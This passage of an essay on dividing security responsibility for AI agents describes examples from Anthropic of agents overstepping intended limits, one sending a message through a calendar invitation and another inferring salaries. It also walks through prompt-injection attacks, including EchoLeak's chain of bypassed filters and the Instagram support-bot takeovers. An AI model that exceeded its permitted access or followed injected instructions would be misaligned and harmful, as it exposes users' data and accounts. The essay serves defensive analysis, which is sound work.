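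The remaining kind is retrieved documents, which the application fetches and adds to the model's input. For a managed platform, CoSAI marks these "Shared", the only one of the table's 21 cells with that label. Ruth's email, including the fake airline notice, falls in this cell, so it has no single owner.

CoSAI says the table shows two points of responsibility for prompt injection, at the upstream and downstream data sources. It doesn't say which rows it means, but they are probably the user's own input and the retrieved documents. For finished software, CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for the retrieved documents, and the same answer would work for Wrenfield. None of the parties controls what strangers write to Ruth, but Wrenfield chooses whether to put their emails into the model's input and what the model can do after reading them.

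### Whether the one-party rule survives "shared"

The word "shared" appears far more often in CoSAI's summary matrix, which compares four ways of buying AI: finished software, a managed platform, a platform for building agents, and rented machines. Each layer has one cell for the customer and one for the provider. Eleven of the customer's 20 cells say "Shared", which looks like a clear breach of the rule that one party is accountable.

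CoSAI defines "shared" to mean that both sides have separate obligations that fit together. Each layer contains many activities, so the detailed charts, whose rows are activities, are a fairer test of how responsibility is divided. Together the charts have 17 rows, each with exactly one accountable party.

Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, similarly argues that the rule holds if activities are divided finely enough. When a company runs its application on Cloudflare's servers and calls Claude on Anthropic's, Cloudflare is accountable for keeping the application running and Anthropic for keeping the model available. Both seem accountable for the platform, but these are separate activities.

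I think this defense works for the layers but not for the summary matrix, which has the worse problem of contradicting itself in seven places. In each, the customer's cell is labeled "Customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full accountability for the customer, but the provider's cell for the same layer is labeled "Provider-managed", which means that the provider owns and operates it. All 20 provider cells have the same label, so this may be a drafting error, but a company that relied on the matrix could end up with the wrong list of duties.

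CoSAI breaks the rule at L4 and L5, where it explicitly has the application developer and the agentic provider share accountability for how the agent behaves. Agents at these levels have the least human supervision, so this is a bad place for an exception. The exception is also unnecessary. CoSAI's announcement describes an agent that negotiates supplier contracts on its own for a financial firm, and no responsibility in that example has to be shared. The platform provider is responsible for the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer for the limits on what it can agree to, and the firm for the business rules and for deciding when a person steps in.

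Dividing the work this finely can leave nobody responsible for an incident as a whole, even if each company is responsible for its own part. CoSAI has the deploying organization maintain the response procedures, but it doesn't fully settle who should detect, contain and clean up an attack that crosses several companies. For that, its appendix offers a sample prompt to give to an AI model along with the framework.

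The Cloud Security Alliance released another scheme, the *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, on June 22, 2026. It builds on a list of 247 control objectives divided among five supply-chain roles and adds an "Agent Owner", who is accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. The two schemes are compatible, since answering for the whole incident can be treated as one more activity with one accountable party. For Ruth's refund, that party would be Wrenfield, which decided to offer the assistant and can switch it off.

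Vellante and Case instead suggest following a decision through five stages: what the business wanted, who gave the agent authority, what the agent did, what changed as a result, and who puts things right. This fits agents well because a single decision, such as a refund, passes through several layers. It also includes recovery, which they consider the least mature part. If an agent has changed a booking, paid a refund and emailed the customer, restoring a database won't show which of those actions should stand.

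### Private people in a scheme for organizations

CoSAI's charts put the end user and the organization in one column, although its role descriptions separate them. Users follow the rules, report problems, limit the data they enter, and "rely on application developers and providers for AI security controls". A separate governance role sets the rules and checks that people follow them. Because the charts combine the two, the party accountable for identity and access management could be an individual user such as Ruth or a company with a security department.

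CoSAI classes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as finished software, the category with the "Highest Provider Responsibility". The provider is accountable for the technical implementation across all layers, and designs the application, its safety systems and its plugins. The customer's responsibilities include governance policies, data classification and user training. This causes little trouble at work, because an employer can take on whatever its employees can't do, but a person who connects their own mailbox to ChatGPT at home has none of these things.

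A user who counts as the "end user or organization" is still accountable for access management. She can decide whether to connect her mailbox and can protect her password, but she can't inspect the provider's code. She can write a rule that stops the assistant from forwarding certain emails only if the provider offers that setting.

One of CoSAI's charts is closer to Ruth's situation. It covers individual and departmental use of services such as ChatGPT, and makes the AI service provider accountable for data governance. But the surrounding guidance is about employees using AI tools at work, with advice on company policy and detecting unapproved tools. CoSAI also puts consumer privacy outside its scope, so it seems to have left consumers out rather than deliberately assigned them these duties. Anyone applying the charts to a consumer product should treat the assistant's provider as both the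 developer and the organization, and leave Ruth with the duties that the role description gives the user.

CoSAI also has no column for the account host. Google, for example, decides what an outside assistant can do in Ruth's Gmail account, and a bank decides which payment requests to accept. The nearest role is the data provider, whose duties concern the quality, origin, privacy and classification of data but don't include refusing an action.

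### The Frontier Model Forum's five actors

Eight days after CoSAI's board approved its framework, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded published a division that does include account hosts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) has five kinds of actor:

- Developers are responsible for the models. They can anticipate how others will use them, and they have more work to do on prompt injection.
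- Deployers serve agents to users. They can restrict access, isolate the agent, watch for odd behavior and keep logs.
- Tooling and harness providers supply parts that developers and deployers build into their agents.
- Third parties, such as merchants and host sites, are the services that an agent deals with. They may be able to detect how much authority it has.
- Users choose what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant.

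This list of parties suits a consumer assistant better than CoSAI's. It separates Ruth from the company that runs the assistant and includes a role for her mail provider. The Forum also notes that the more permissions a user grants, the more damage is possible, and concludes that users need help understanding the risks and granting and revoking access. Whoever designs the permission screen is therefore partly responsible for providing that help.

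But the Forum mostly describes what each actor *can* do, without making anyone accountable for anything specific. The entry for tooling providers only defines them, and the entry for third parties mentions an ability they may or may not have. The list follows the principle that security guidance should match the layers each actor controls. Anthropic similarly writes that security depends on choices by every party, and it doesn't name an owner either. After an incident, Wrenfield and its suppliers could agree with both documents and still disagree about who had to fix what.

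ShanShan Pa's 2025 article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, divides responsibility among only three parties. Pa compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the AI platform to a dealership or rental company, and the customer to a driver. Pa treats the customer and end user as one party, as CoSAI does in its charts, but has the platform manage users' access, while CoSAI makes the end user or organization accountable for it. The comparison to a driver doesn't fit prompt injection. Drivers are responsible for their driving because they control the car, but a stranger's email can change what Ruth's assistant does without her noticing.

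### Authors, interests and adoption

The companies that would have to follow these schemes wrote most of them. CoSAI names Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors, and the reviewers include people from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell. Neither list includes a consumer organization. CoSAI openly describes the commercial benefits, including faster sales and lower support costs for vendors. Microsoft advises customers to begin with finished products, such as its own Copilot, because these leave customers with the fewest duties. This advice is reasonable for a company without security staff, but it also helps Microsoft sell Copilot.

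These interests may help to explain the gaps in the assignments, though they don't make the assignments wrong. Large suppliers and their business customers both want a clear division of responsibility between them, and CoSAI provides one in some detail. Private users had no representative involved to ask where they fit.

None of the schemes is binding. CoSAI labels its framework a "Non-Standards Track" document and leaves consequences, liability and remedies to law, contracts and company policy. It advises companies to write the assignments into contracts with suppliers. A company with enough bargaining power can do that, but Ruth accepts whatever terms the assistant's provider offers.

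There is little sign of adoption so far. CoSAI has a special interest group working on the framework and lists it among its achievements in a July review of its second year (CoSAI, 2026), but the review names no company that has adopted it. The Cloud Security Alliance has joined CoSAI's technical steering committee, which might bring the two schemes closer together. CoSAI Wizards' *Layer Integration Matrix*, an interactive tool on the site of Bill Stout, who co-wrote the framework, still uses draft version 0.7. It defines "shared" as doing some of the work or supporting it, which differs from the definition in the final summary matrix.

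Amazon had no AI version of its shared responsibility model when CoSAI's framework came out. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the security page for AWS's agent platform, divides responsibility between AWS and the customer in the same way as the company's general cloud model.

According to Chuvala, a companion site to the framework planned to show how it applies to xAI's Grok Enterprise, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, but Anthropic was not on the list. In June, Chuvala, who sells consulting on the subject, wrote an unofficial version for Claude. That version makes a company that builds on Claude accountable for authenticating its users and authorizing what they do, and says that using Anthropic's agent tools doesn't transfer that duty to Anthropic. This agrees with CoSAI's charts.

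Other parts of the mapping depart from the framework. CoSAI numbers human interventions from T1, a soft correction, to T5, an emergency shutdown. Chuvala's T1 is approval before every action and T5 is a review after the fact, so higher numbers mean weaker control. Two companies using these documents could both write "T5" in a contract, with one meaning an emergency shutdown and the other a review after the fact. Chuvala also treats Amazon's Bedrock as rented infrastructure, while CoSAI lists it as a managed platform, where the provider has more duties.

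## What the model developer can secure and what it cannot

In CoSAI's charts, the model provider is accountable for the model's own safety systems but has no role in access management. How much Wrenfield can rely on those safety systems depends on how they work. The developer has four main ways to stop a fake airline notice from steering the model. It can train the model to ignore such text, to rank some instructions above others, and to stop and ask before doing something irreversible. It can also run separate software that looks for attacks.

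### Training, ranking, screening and pausing

To train a model against prompt injection, a developer gives it tasks in which a document or web page contains planted instructions, and rewards it for finishing the user's task without following them. Anthropic and other developers do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward. The model learns to resist attacks similar to those in its training. The developer can only find out how well it resists a new kind of attack by testing it.

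An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of the sources in the model's input that the model is trained to follow. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in which the operator's system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks anything a tool returns. When a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never read the lower one. In Wrenfield's assistant, the refund policy would rank first, Ruth's instructions second and her email last.

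This helps, but the ranking is a learned tendency that nothing enforces. Even the labels that show where Ruth's email begins and ends reach the model in the same stream of text as the email. Ordinary use also complicates the ranking. If Ruth types "do whatever the airline's email asks", she gives the email's instructions the same rank as her own, even though a stranger may have written them.

Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller models, that estimate whether a piece of text is an attack. Anthropic runs them on the model's input, its output and its activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. A developer can update a classifier faster than it can retrain a model. But classifiers miss some attacks and flag some honest text, and because attacks are rare, even a good classifier raises many false alarms. If one email in 10,000 is an attack and the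 classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest mail, it will flag about 100 honest emails for every attack it catches. Wrenfield's customers would not tolerate that for long, and somebody would loosen the threshold so that the classifier flagged less mail.

Classifiers can also scan content at the wrong time. Many agents save notes for later use, and an attacker can use an email to plant a false "fact" that looks harmless when the agent saves it. The agent may act on the note weeks after the classifier scanned the email, when it is working from its own memory. Anthropic calls this memory poisoning and says that an agent can also poison its own memory by saving a mistaken inference.

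Anthropic trains Claude to pause by putting it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for asking instead of assuming. Anthropic's NIST submission reports that Claude asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the hardest tasks, more than double the rate on the easiest. These rates don't show whether Claude asks at the right moments, and Anthropic concedes that it may not.

Irreversible actions can be hard to identify. Cancelling a flexible ticket does little harm, but cancelling a non-refundable one can cost the customer the whole fare, and the two tool calls may look identical. Wrenfield can explain the difference in the tool's description, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark an action as destructive there. The model also has to detect a reason to pause, and it may not if it has accepted the fake notice's claim that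 the refund belongs in a new account.

### Published attack rates

Developers used to test defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its own rules) mostly with lists of known attacks. Those tests were misleading because real attackers can study a defense and adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses, adjusting their attacks to each one and trying repeatedly. Most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

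Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include tests against adaptive attackers. One card's table of contents has separate entries for external red teaming (attacks by outside testers), a live bug bounty, and adaptive attacks on coding, computer use and browser use. The separate entries matter because results differ greatly between products. VentureBeat pointed out these differences in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which also gave attack success rates by number of attempts and with or without added safeguards.

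The table lists those figures alongside later ones. The browser and Gray Swan rows come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview. The later coding rows come from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
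| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, first attempt | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | 80.41% without safeguards, 7.43% with them | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | 0.68% without safeguards, 0% with them | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
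| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark, first attempt | 0.1% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

Models have quickly become more resistant to prompt injection. In a benchmark of 19 scenarios run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, about 18% of first attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6, compared with 0.1% against Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic listed injection resistance among the largest gains in its agent safety tests.

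The progress isn't uniform, though. On coding and computer-use safety, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 also has a worse coding figure in the table than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but the two figures come from different tests. Rates are meaningful only when compared with others from the same test, so the difference probably reflects the tests more than the models.

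OpenAI reported a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites the company's October 7 report that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% robust against attacks through outside content. If robustness is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 2.87% of the indirect ones got through. The indirect figure matters to Wrenfield because strangers reach its assistant through Ruth's mail.

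PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark in which attacks succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to advertise this. Still, the claim fits the pattern of 2025, in which models that resisted every existing test failed a new one.

### Two hundred attempts

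If an attack has a 0.5% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A thousand emails with a one-in-a-thousand chance each give about the same result, because 1/*p* attempts at a small probability *p* always give close to 1 − 1/*e*. To hold the chance to 5% over 200 attempts, the developer would have to cut the success rate of each attempt to about one in 3,900, roughly twenty times lower.

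Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict the next. Real attempts aren't independent, as the Opus 4.6 figures show. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, but the testers reached 78.6% only by the 200th. This is probably because attempts succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and almost never in others. When the chance of success varies like this between scenarios, applying the formula to the average overstates the risk.

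Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that make things worse for the defender. An attacker who fails can change the email and try again, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. Anyone can rent Wrenfield's model, so an attacker can also build a rough copy of the assistant and spend a week finding wording that works. He may make hundreds of attempts on the copy before he sends Ruth the first email.

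Independence hardly matters for Wrenfield's total losses. If its customers' assistants read a million fake notices and each has a 0.5% chance of working, the expected number of successes is 5,000, even if the successes cluster. Clustering changes only how much the total varies around that average.

Even after 200 independent attempts fail in a row, the true success rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A figure like Fable 5's 0.41% could be the share of single attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. In the first case, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. In the second, the model is far more resistant. An operator comparing two models needs to know which rate each figure reports.

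By contrast, the code that compares a refund's destination with Ruth's card refuses the stranger's account on every attempt, whatever the email says. Such code can have bugs, but once a programmer fixes one, the same attack stops working for every customer.

### What a perfect model would still not know

Even a model that never follows an injected instruction can't determine on its own whether a user is authorized. For example, Ruth's neighbor might sign in to his own Wrenfield account and write, "Please cancel my wife's booking, she asked me to." He may be telling the truth, and the model can judge whether the request sounds plausible. But whether he is allowed to cancel it depends on Wrenfield's records and on whether his wife has given him access.

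Wrenfield could put those records into the prompt so that the model could make the comparison. But if Wrenfield has the records at hand, its own code can do this, and will do it the same way every time.

Anthropic gives two examples from office work in which nobody attacks the agent. An agent without access to email finds that it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information. Each agent uses only the access it has. Anthropic writes that whether such a workaround is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent can't see.

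The salary example should worry operators as well as developers. The agent was allowed to read every file it opened, so a check on each document would have passed too. Better training by the developer might make the model more hesitant to combine those files, and simple code could not easily do the same. But the employer still has to declare salaries off limits and decide whether an agent with that job needs to see offer letters at all.

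### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending an employee an email, which the employee didn't even have to open. The flaw became known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Cross cites it as a case in which indirect injection could steal data with no action by the user. OpenAI had trained the underlying model. Microsoft was the operator and also hosted the mail and files.

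Several defenses failed in a row. The email was worded to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material, and the model followed the stranger's instructions. Its answer included a web address containing the confidential data. A filter should have removed outside addresses but missed one way of writing them. The employee's browser then tried to load the address automatically, as browsers do with pictures. A rule restricted which sites the browser could contact, but it allowed a Microsoft service that would pass the request on.

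Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers. OpenAI could have trained a later model to resist similar emails, but it did not control which messages Copilot retrieved, how the application filtered the answer, or what the browser was allowed to load.

In this case, the data would have left when an answer was displayed, without any tool call to send a message. If Wrenfield checks every refund but lets its app load pictures from any address the model writes, a stranger could still use an email to steal Ruth's itinerary the same way. Loading an outside address is an action and needs a check like any other. The Frontier Model Forum describes one such check, which stops agents from automatically fetching addresses that aren't already in a public index. This blocks addresses an attacker has made up to carry stolen data.

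Microsoft was also in an easier position than Wrenfield would be, because it ran the assistant, the mail service and the filter, and could repair all of them without asking another company. Wrenfield would have to fix its app while a separate mail provider kept delivering the emails.

### Anthropic's argument to NIST

EchoLeak fits the argument that Anthropic made to NIST in March 2026. In Anthropic's example, the same model falls for the same injection twice, first in a sandbox (a closed environment with few permissions) and then with broad access to files and a store of credentials. The failure is the same both times, but the consequences differ. Anthropic concludes that buyers should ask how much damage a compromised model could do before they ask whether anyone can compromise it. It also says that no model will ever be perfectly robust, and that designs which depend on perfect behavior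 will eventually fail.

Anthropic sells models, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that the harness and the environment determine the consequences. If they do, its customers, who usually control both, will take much of the blame when something goes wrong. The submission also asks the government to favor measurement and information-sharing over technical mandates, and argues that market incentives are "broadly aligned" with better security. But it later says that market incentives for agent tools currently reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly". If the later statement is right, the market is a weak substitute for rules, at least for those tools.

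According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's guidance of March 2026 likewise tells builders to limit the effect of manipulation that succeeds. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a model to sell, so better support comes from people who don't. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same conclusion. The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter in August 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Attack rates have fallen a long way since then, but that doesn't refute him, because he was asking for security, not just a lower rate.

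Anthropic's argument also applies to Anthropic when it is the operator. It runs Claude's own apps and a version of Claude that acts inside the Chrome browser, and it controls the harness in both. It first released the Chrome version to about a thousand subscribers and added safeguards before making it available to all paying users. By its own reasoning, it couldn't excuse a bad loss in that product by pointing to the limits of training.

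So the argument holds, but more narrowly than a model seller might want. An operator's expected loss from attacks is roughly the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each successful attack. Wrenfield can do most to limit the damage, while the developer can do most to reduce the share that succeed. If the developer halves that share, it halves this loss for every customer at once, which no single operator can do.

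### What the developer still owes

The developer's first duty is to measure its model's weaknesses and publish the results in a form that operators can use. Besides a percentage, Wrenfield needs to know which product the testers attacked, how many attempts they made, whether they could adapt their attacks, and whether the added safeguards were on. The results for Opus 4.6 with and without safeguards show why the last point matters. In the browser, safeguards cut successful attacks by more than 90%, while in the graphical interface more than half of the attacks still succeeded by the 200th attempt. An operator that rents the model without those safeguards should plan for the higher success rate.

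Even detailed figures may not apply to the operator's product. Anthropic reports results for coding, computer use and browsing, but Wrenfield's assistant reads mail and calls a refund function. Anthropic criticizes existing benchmarks for testing models in isolation, against artificial attacks, in settings unlike real deployments. In April it also said that companies test their own systems by their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results. Outside benchmarks such as Gray Swan's fill part of this gap. Developers could fill more of it by giving operators their own attack tools, so that Wrenfield could test its assistant with them before it goes on sale.

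Operators also need notice when a model's behavior changes. Each new version can respond differently to the same prompt, and a prompt injection rate measured on one version doesn't carry over to the next. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, published the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 on September 1, and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9.

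Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* is a good example of such notice. It warns operators that the model behaves differently from earlier ones. It has a section on instructions written for earlier models, and another on approvals for operators whose users approve steps as the agent works or whose prompts contain approval rules. If Wrenfield's only protection against an unwanted refund is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ask first, a new model version can change how well that protection works. Wrenfield should therefore test each version before switching, and the developer should keep the old one available long enough for Wrenfield to do so.

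Handling vulnerability reports is harder for a model than for ordinary software. A researcher who gets Wrenfield's assistant to misdirect a refund has found a missing check at Wrenfield, and may also have found wording that works on every product built on the same model. Wrenfield can add the check, but only the developer can address the wording. The developer should reproduce the attack, update its classifiers, add the case to the next model's training, and warn other operators if they are exposed. It can't promise a complete repair, since a reworded attack may still work, but it can say what it changed and how far the success rate fell. Developers and researchers disagree about which reports count as vulnerabilities, and some developers have refused reports that they considered the operator's problem.

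The last duty concerns the kits that developers supply for building agents. When a developer writes the harness code as well as the model, the argument about consequences applies to that code too. Anthropic asks NIST to spell out what "secure-by-default" should mean for companies that make tools, and it would be reasonable to hold Anthropic's own agent kits to the same standard. For example, a kit could treat any tool without a label as destructive and require approval before it runs. Wrenfield could turn that off for mail search with one deliberate line of code. If Wrenfield forgot to label the refund tool, the assistant would stop and ask Ruth, which would delay her by a few seconds.

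## How the operator's code decides which actions are allowed

When the model calls the refund tool, Wrenfield's code receives a booking number, an amount and a destination for the money. The model wrote all three and may have copied them from a stranger's email, so the code should treat them as a proposal. The harness adds the identity of the signed-in customer and the task she opened the session for, neither of which the model can write. Code outside the model then compares the user, the action, the resource and the task with Wrenfield's records and either allows or refuses the refund.

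### The check for one refund

In outline, the code looks like this:

```
refund(call, session):
    user    = session.user          # from the login, not from the chat
    task    = session.task          # set by the app before any mail is read
    booking = lock(bookings[call.booking_number])

    if "refund" not in task.allowed_actions:    refuse
    if booking.owner != user:                   refuse
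    if booking.flight_status != "cancelled":    refuse
    if booking.already_refunded:                refuse
    if call.amount != booking.amount_paid:      refuse
    if call.destination != booking.card:        refuse

    pay(booking.card, booking.amount_paid)
    booking.already_refunded = true
    log(user, task, call)
```

The comparisons rely on Wrenfield's login system and booking records, which an email to Ruth can't change. The last comparison stops the fake airline notice. Wrenfield could also drop the amount and destination fields, since the booking record already holds both.

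When two refund calls arrive together, the lock stops both from reading the booking as not yet refunded. Lost replies are harder to handle. If the payment company pays but its confirmation never arrives, a retry could pay Ruth a second time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives retries as an example of a problem that a check on the original call can't solve. The usual remedy is to attach a unique reference to each payment so the payment company can ignore repeats.

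The code must also execute exactly the request that it checked. In Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, the harness freezes a copy of the complete request, authorizes that copy and then runs it. Otherwise a later step could change a detail such as the amount after the check had passed.

Wrenfield has to set the task before the model reads any outside text. Ruth could tap a button marked "Refund a cancelled flight", or a model could choose the task from her first sentence alone. If the model could change the task after reading her mail, the fake notice could change it too. Zhou and Zhang's Conseca system follows this rule by deriving its policies only from context designated as trusted.

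The best place for the check is the refund service itself, so that Wrenfield's website, its call-center software and any future agent all have to pass it. Wrenfield will probably have to build the check itself, because *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that public agent frameworks lack built-in authorization. Mellafe Zuvic's findings were similar.

A single wrong line can defeat all of this. Suppose a programmer gives the tool a field for the customer's email address and replaces the first line with this one:

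```
    user = call.customer_email      # filled in by the model
```

A stranger now signs in to his own account and types, "I'm Ruth, and this is my email address." The model copies the address into the call, and the code finds that it matches the owner of Ruth's booking. The code still compares the owner with the user, but it identifies the user by the stranger's claim instead of his login. In the refund function the damage is small, because the money can go only to Ruth's card. In a function that resets passwords, the same mistake lets the stranger take over Ruth's account.

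### The Instagram takeovers of April 17 to May 31, 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems (Tangermann, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, 2026). People who had lost access to an Instagram account could ask it to email them a password reset link. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list April 17 as the date of the breach and May 31 as the date Meta discovered it.

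KrebsOnSecurity (2026) described the method based on a video that pro-Iranian hackers had posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the victim's home town. He began a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and he used it to set a new password.

That weekend, attackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. SecurityWeek reported that the retailer Sephora was also a victim.

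In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". That code should have rejected any address that did not match the one on the account. Instead, the system sent the reset link to whatever address the requester gave. Meta's description differs slightly from the video, in which the assistant first linked the new address to the account. In both versions, the system accepted an address from the conversation as if it belonged to the account's owner.

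A new password was enough to log in only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers said their method failed against accounts that had it on. Meta and the hackers, who had the most direct knowledge, agree that changing the email address didn't let the hackers complete two-factor authentication, although Tangermann wrote that it did.

Meta counted 20,225 affected people, including 30 in Maine and 37 in Nebraska. The count covers users without a second factor whose passwords someone reset through the tool and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It excludes people whose passwords an attacker reset but whose second factor blocked the login. SecurityWeek pointed out that the true number may be smaller because some of those counted may have reset their own passwords and logged in normally, and Meta called its Nebraska figure an upper bound for the same reason.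 *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reported less carefully that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people of a compromise.

On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched off the support tool and cancelled the reset links it had sent through the faulty path. It made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again. Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and began reviewing similar recovery systems across its products. It didn't know what personal information the attackers had seen, but they could have read private messages.

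### A better model or a better check

If Meta had kept the faulty code but used a model that never follows injected instructions, the attacks would still have worked, because the attackers didn't inject any. They typed requests into the chat as any user would, and the tool was designed to send reset links.

A more suspicious model might have refused some of them, but it might also have refused honest people who write to support from their home towns or ask to use a new address because they have lost the old one. If the model can't see which address is on file, it may have no way to tell an honest request from a dishonest one with the same wording. *SudoBench* (2026) tested models on pairs of requests like this, one authorized and one not. Without any information about authorization, the models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They handled both correctly in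 5.8%. With information about permissions, their score on confused-deputy cases rose from 4.9% to 51.8%, which is still much too low for a system that hands out password resets.

Suppose Meta had kept the model but added code to compare the supplied address with the one on file. The code would refuse the request if the two differed, so this attack would fail no matter what the attacker typed.

The comparison also blocks an account's real owner if they have lost access to the old mailbox. That person needs another way to prove who they are. Meta would have to write code that decides what proof is enough, because letting the model decide from its impression of the conversation would bring back the vulnerability.

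This attack needed very little persuasion, and a human employee with the same faulty reset tool could have made the same mistake thousands of times. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told KrebsOnSecurity that chatbots are as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff, which is a good reason to expect more attacks on support chatbots.

Meta's statement that the tool worked is therefore fair as a description of the model but a poor defense of the product, because a recovery assistant depends on the check behind it and Meta deployed the two together. The vulnerability also stayed open for about six weeks. A working system would have sent no reset links to addresses not on file, so an alert on any such link could have exposed the problem in April.

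Meta built the assistant, ran it and hosted the accounts, so the case doesn't establish how three separate companies should divide the work. It does show that Meta failed to compare the request with the account's own records. For a Wrenfield booking, Wrenfield is responsible for making that comparison.

### Permissions that last for one task

The refund check protects one tool, and a useful assistant may have dozens. Silverlock's answer is to limit what the agent can do during each task, so fewer decisions depend on a rule being perfect.

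When a task starts, software outside the model sets the maximum permissions the agent can have. These cover only actions that the task's template allows and that the user and the agent service are both permitted to take. The owners of the data can reduce them further. The agent then receives a credential that expires no later than the task does. The credential works only with a secret key that the harness holds, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. The agent can't increase its maximum permissions while it works, even by asking a person.

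The ceiling can also drop partway through a task, using a mechanism Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a finance team's ledgers every night. It starts with permission to fetch the report, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance channel. The report contains protected data, so the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed that the agent can no longer contact the processor or its support desk.

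Someone has planted a note in one of the ledgers instructing the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness blocks the attachment, and the network separately blocks a direct connection to the same destination. The agent can still post its summary, which contains only a status and some totals, with no free text that could include the account history.

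Wrenfield could do something similar for Ruth. Once the assistant has read her mail, the harness could remove every tool that sends text to outsiders, while still allowing a refund to her own card. If she then wanted to email a hotel, she would have to start a new task.

Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet will block harmless work as well as attacks. Somebody also has to write a template for each kind of task. Silverlock proposes using logs to find permissions that successful tasks never use and refusals that seem to prevent legitimate work. A person still has to approve each change to a template, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine.

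Some leaks would remain, for instance through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over. Silverlock also has no full solution for an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If Ruth and a colleague share an assistant, it might use a fact from her mailbox to answer his question.

Cloudflare sells network services that could enforce such limits, so it would benefit if companies adopted the design. Silverlock describes an architecture but reports no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much work it blocks.

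### Tracking where data came from

A task limit can stop an action even if there is no record of what prompted it. Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorization decision requires knowing who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks the sources of content.

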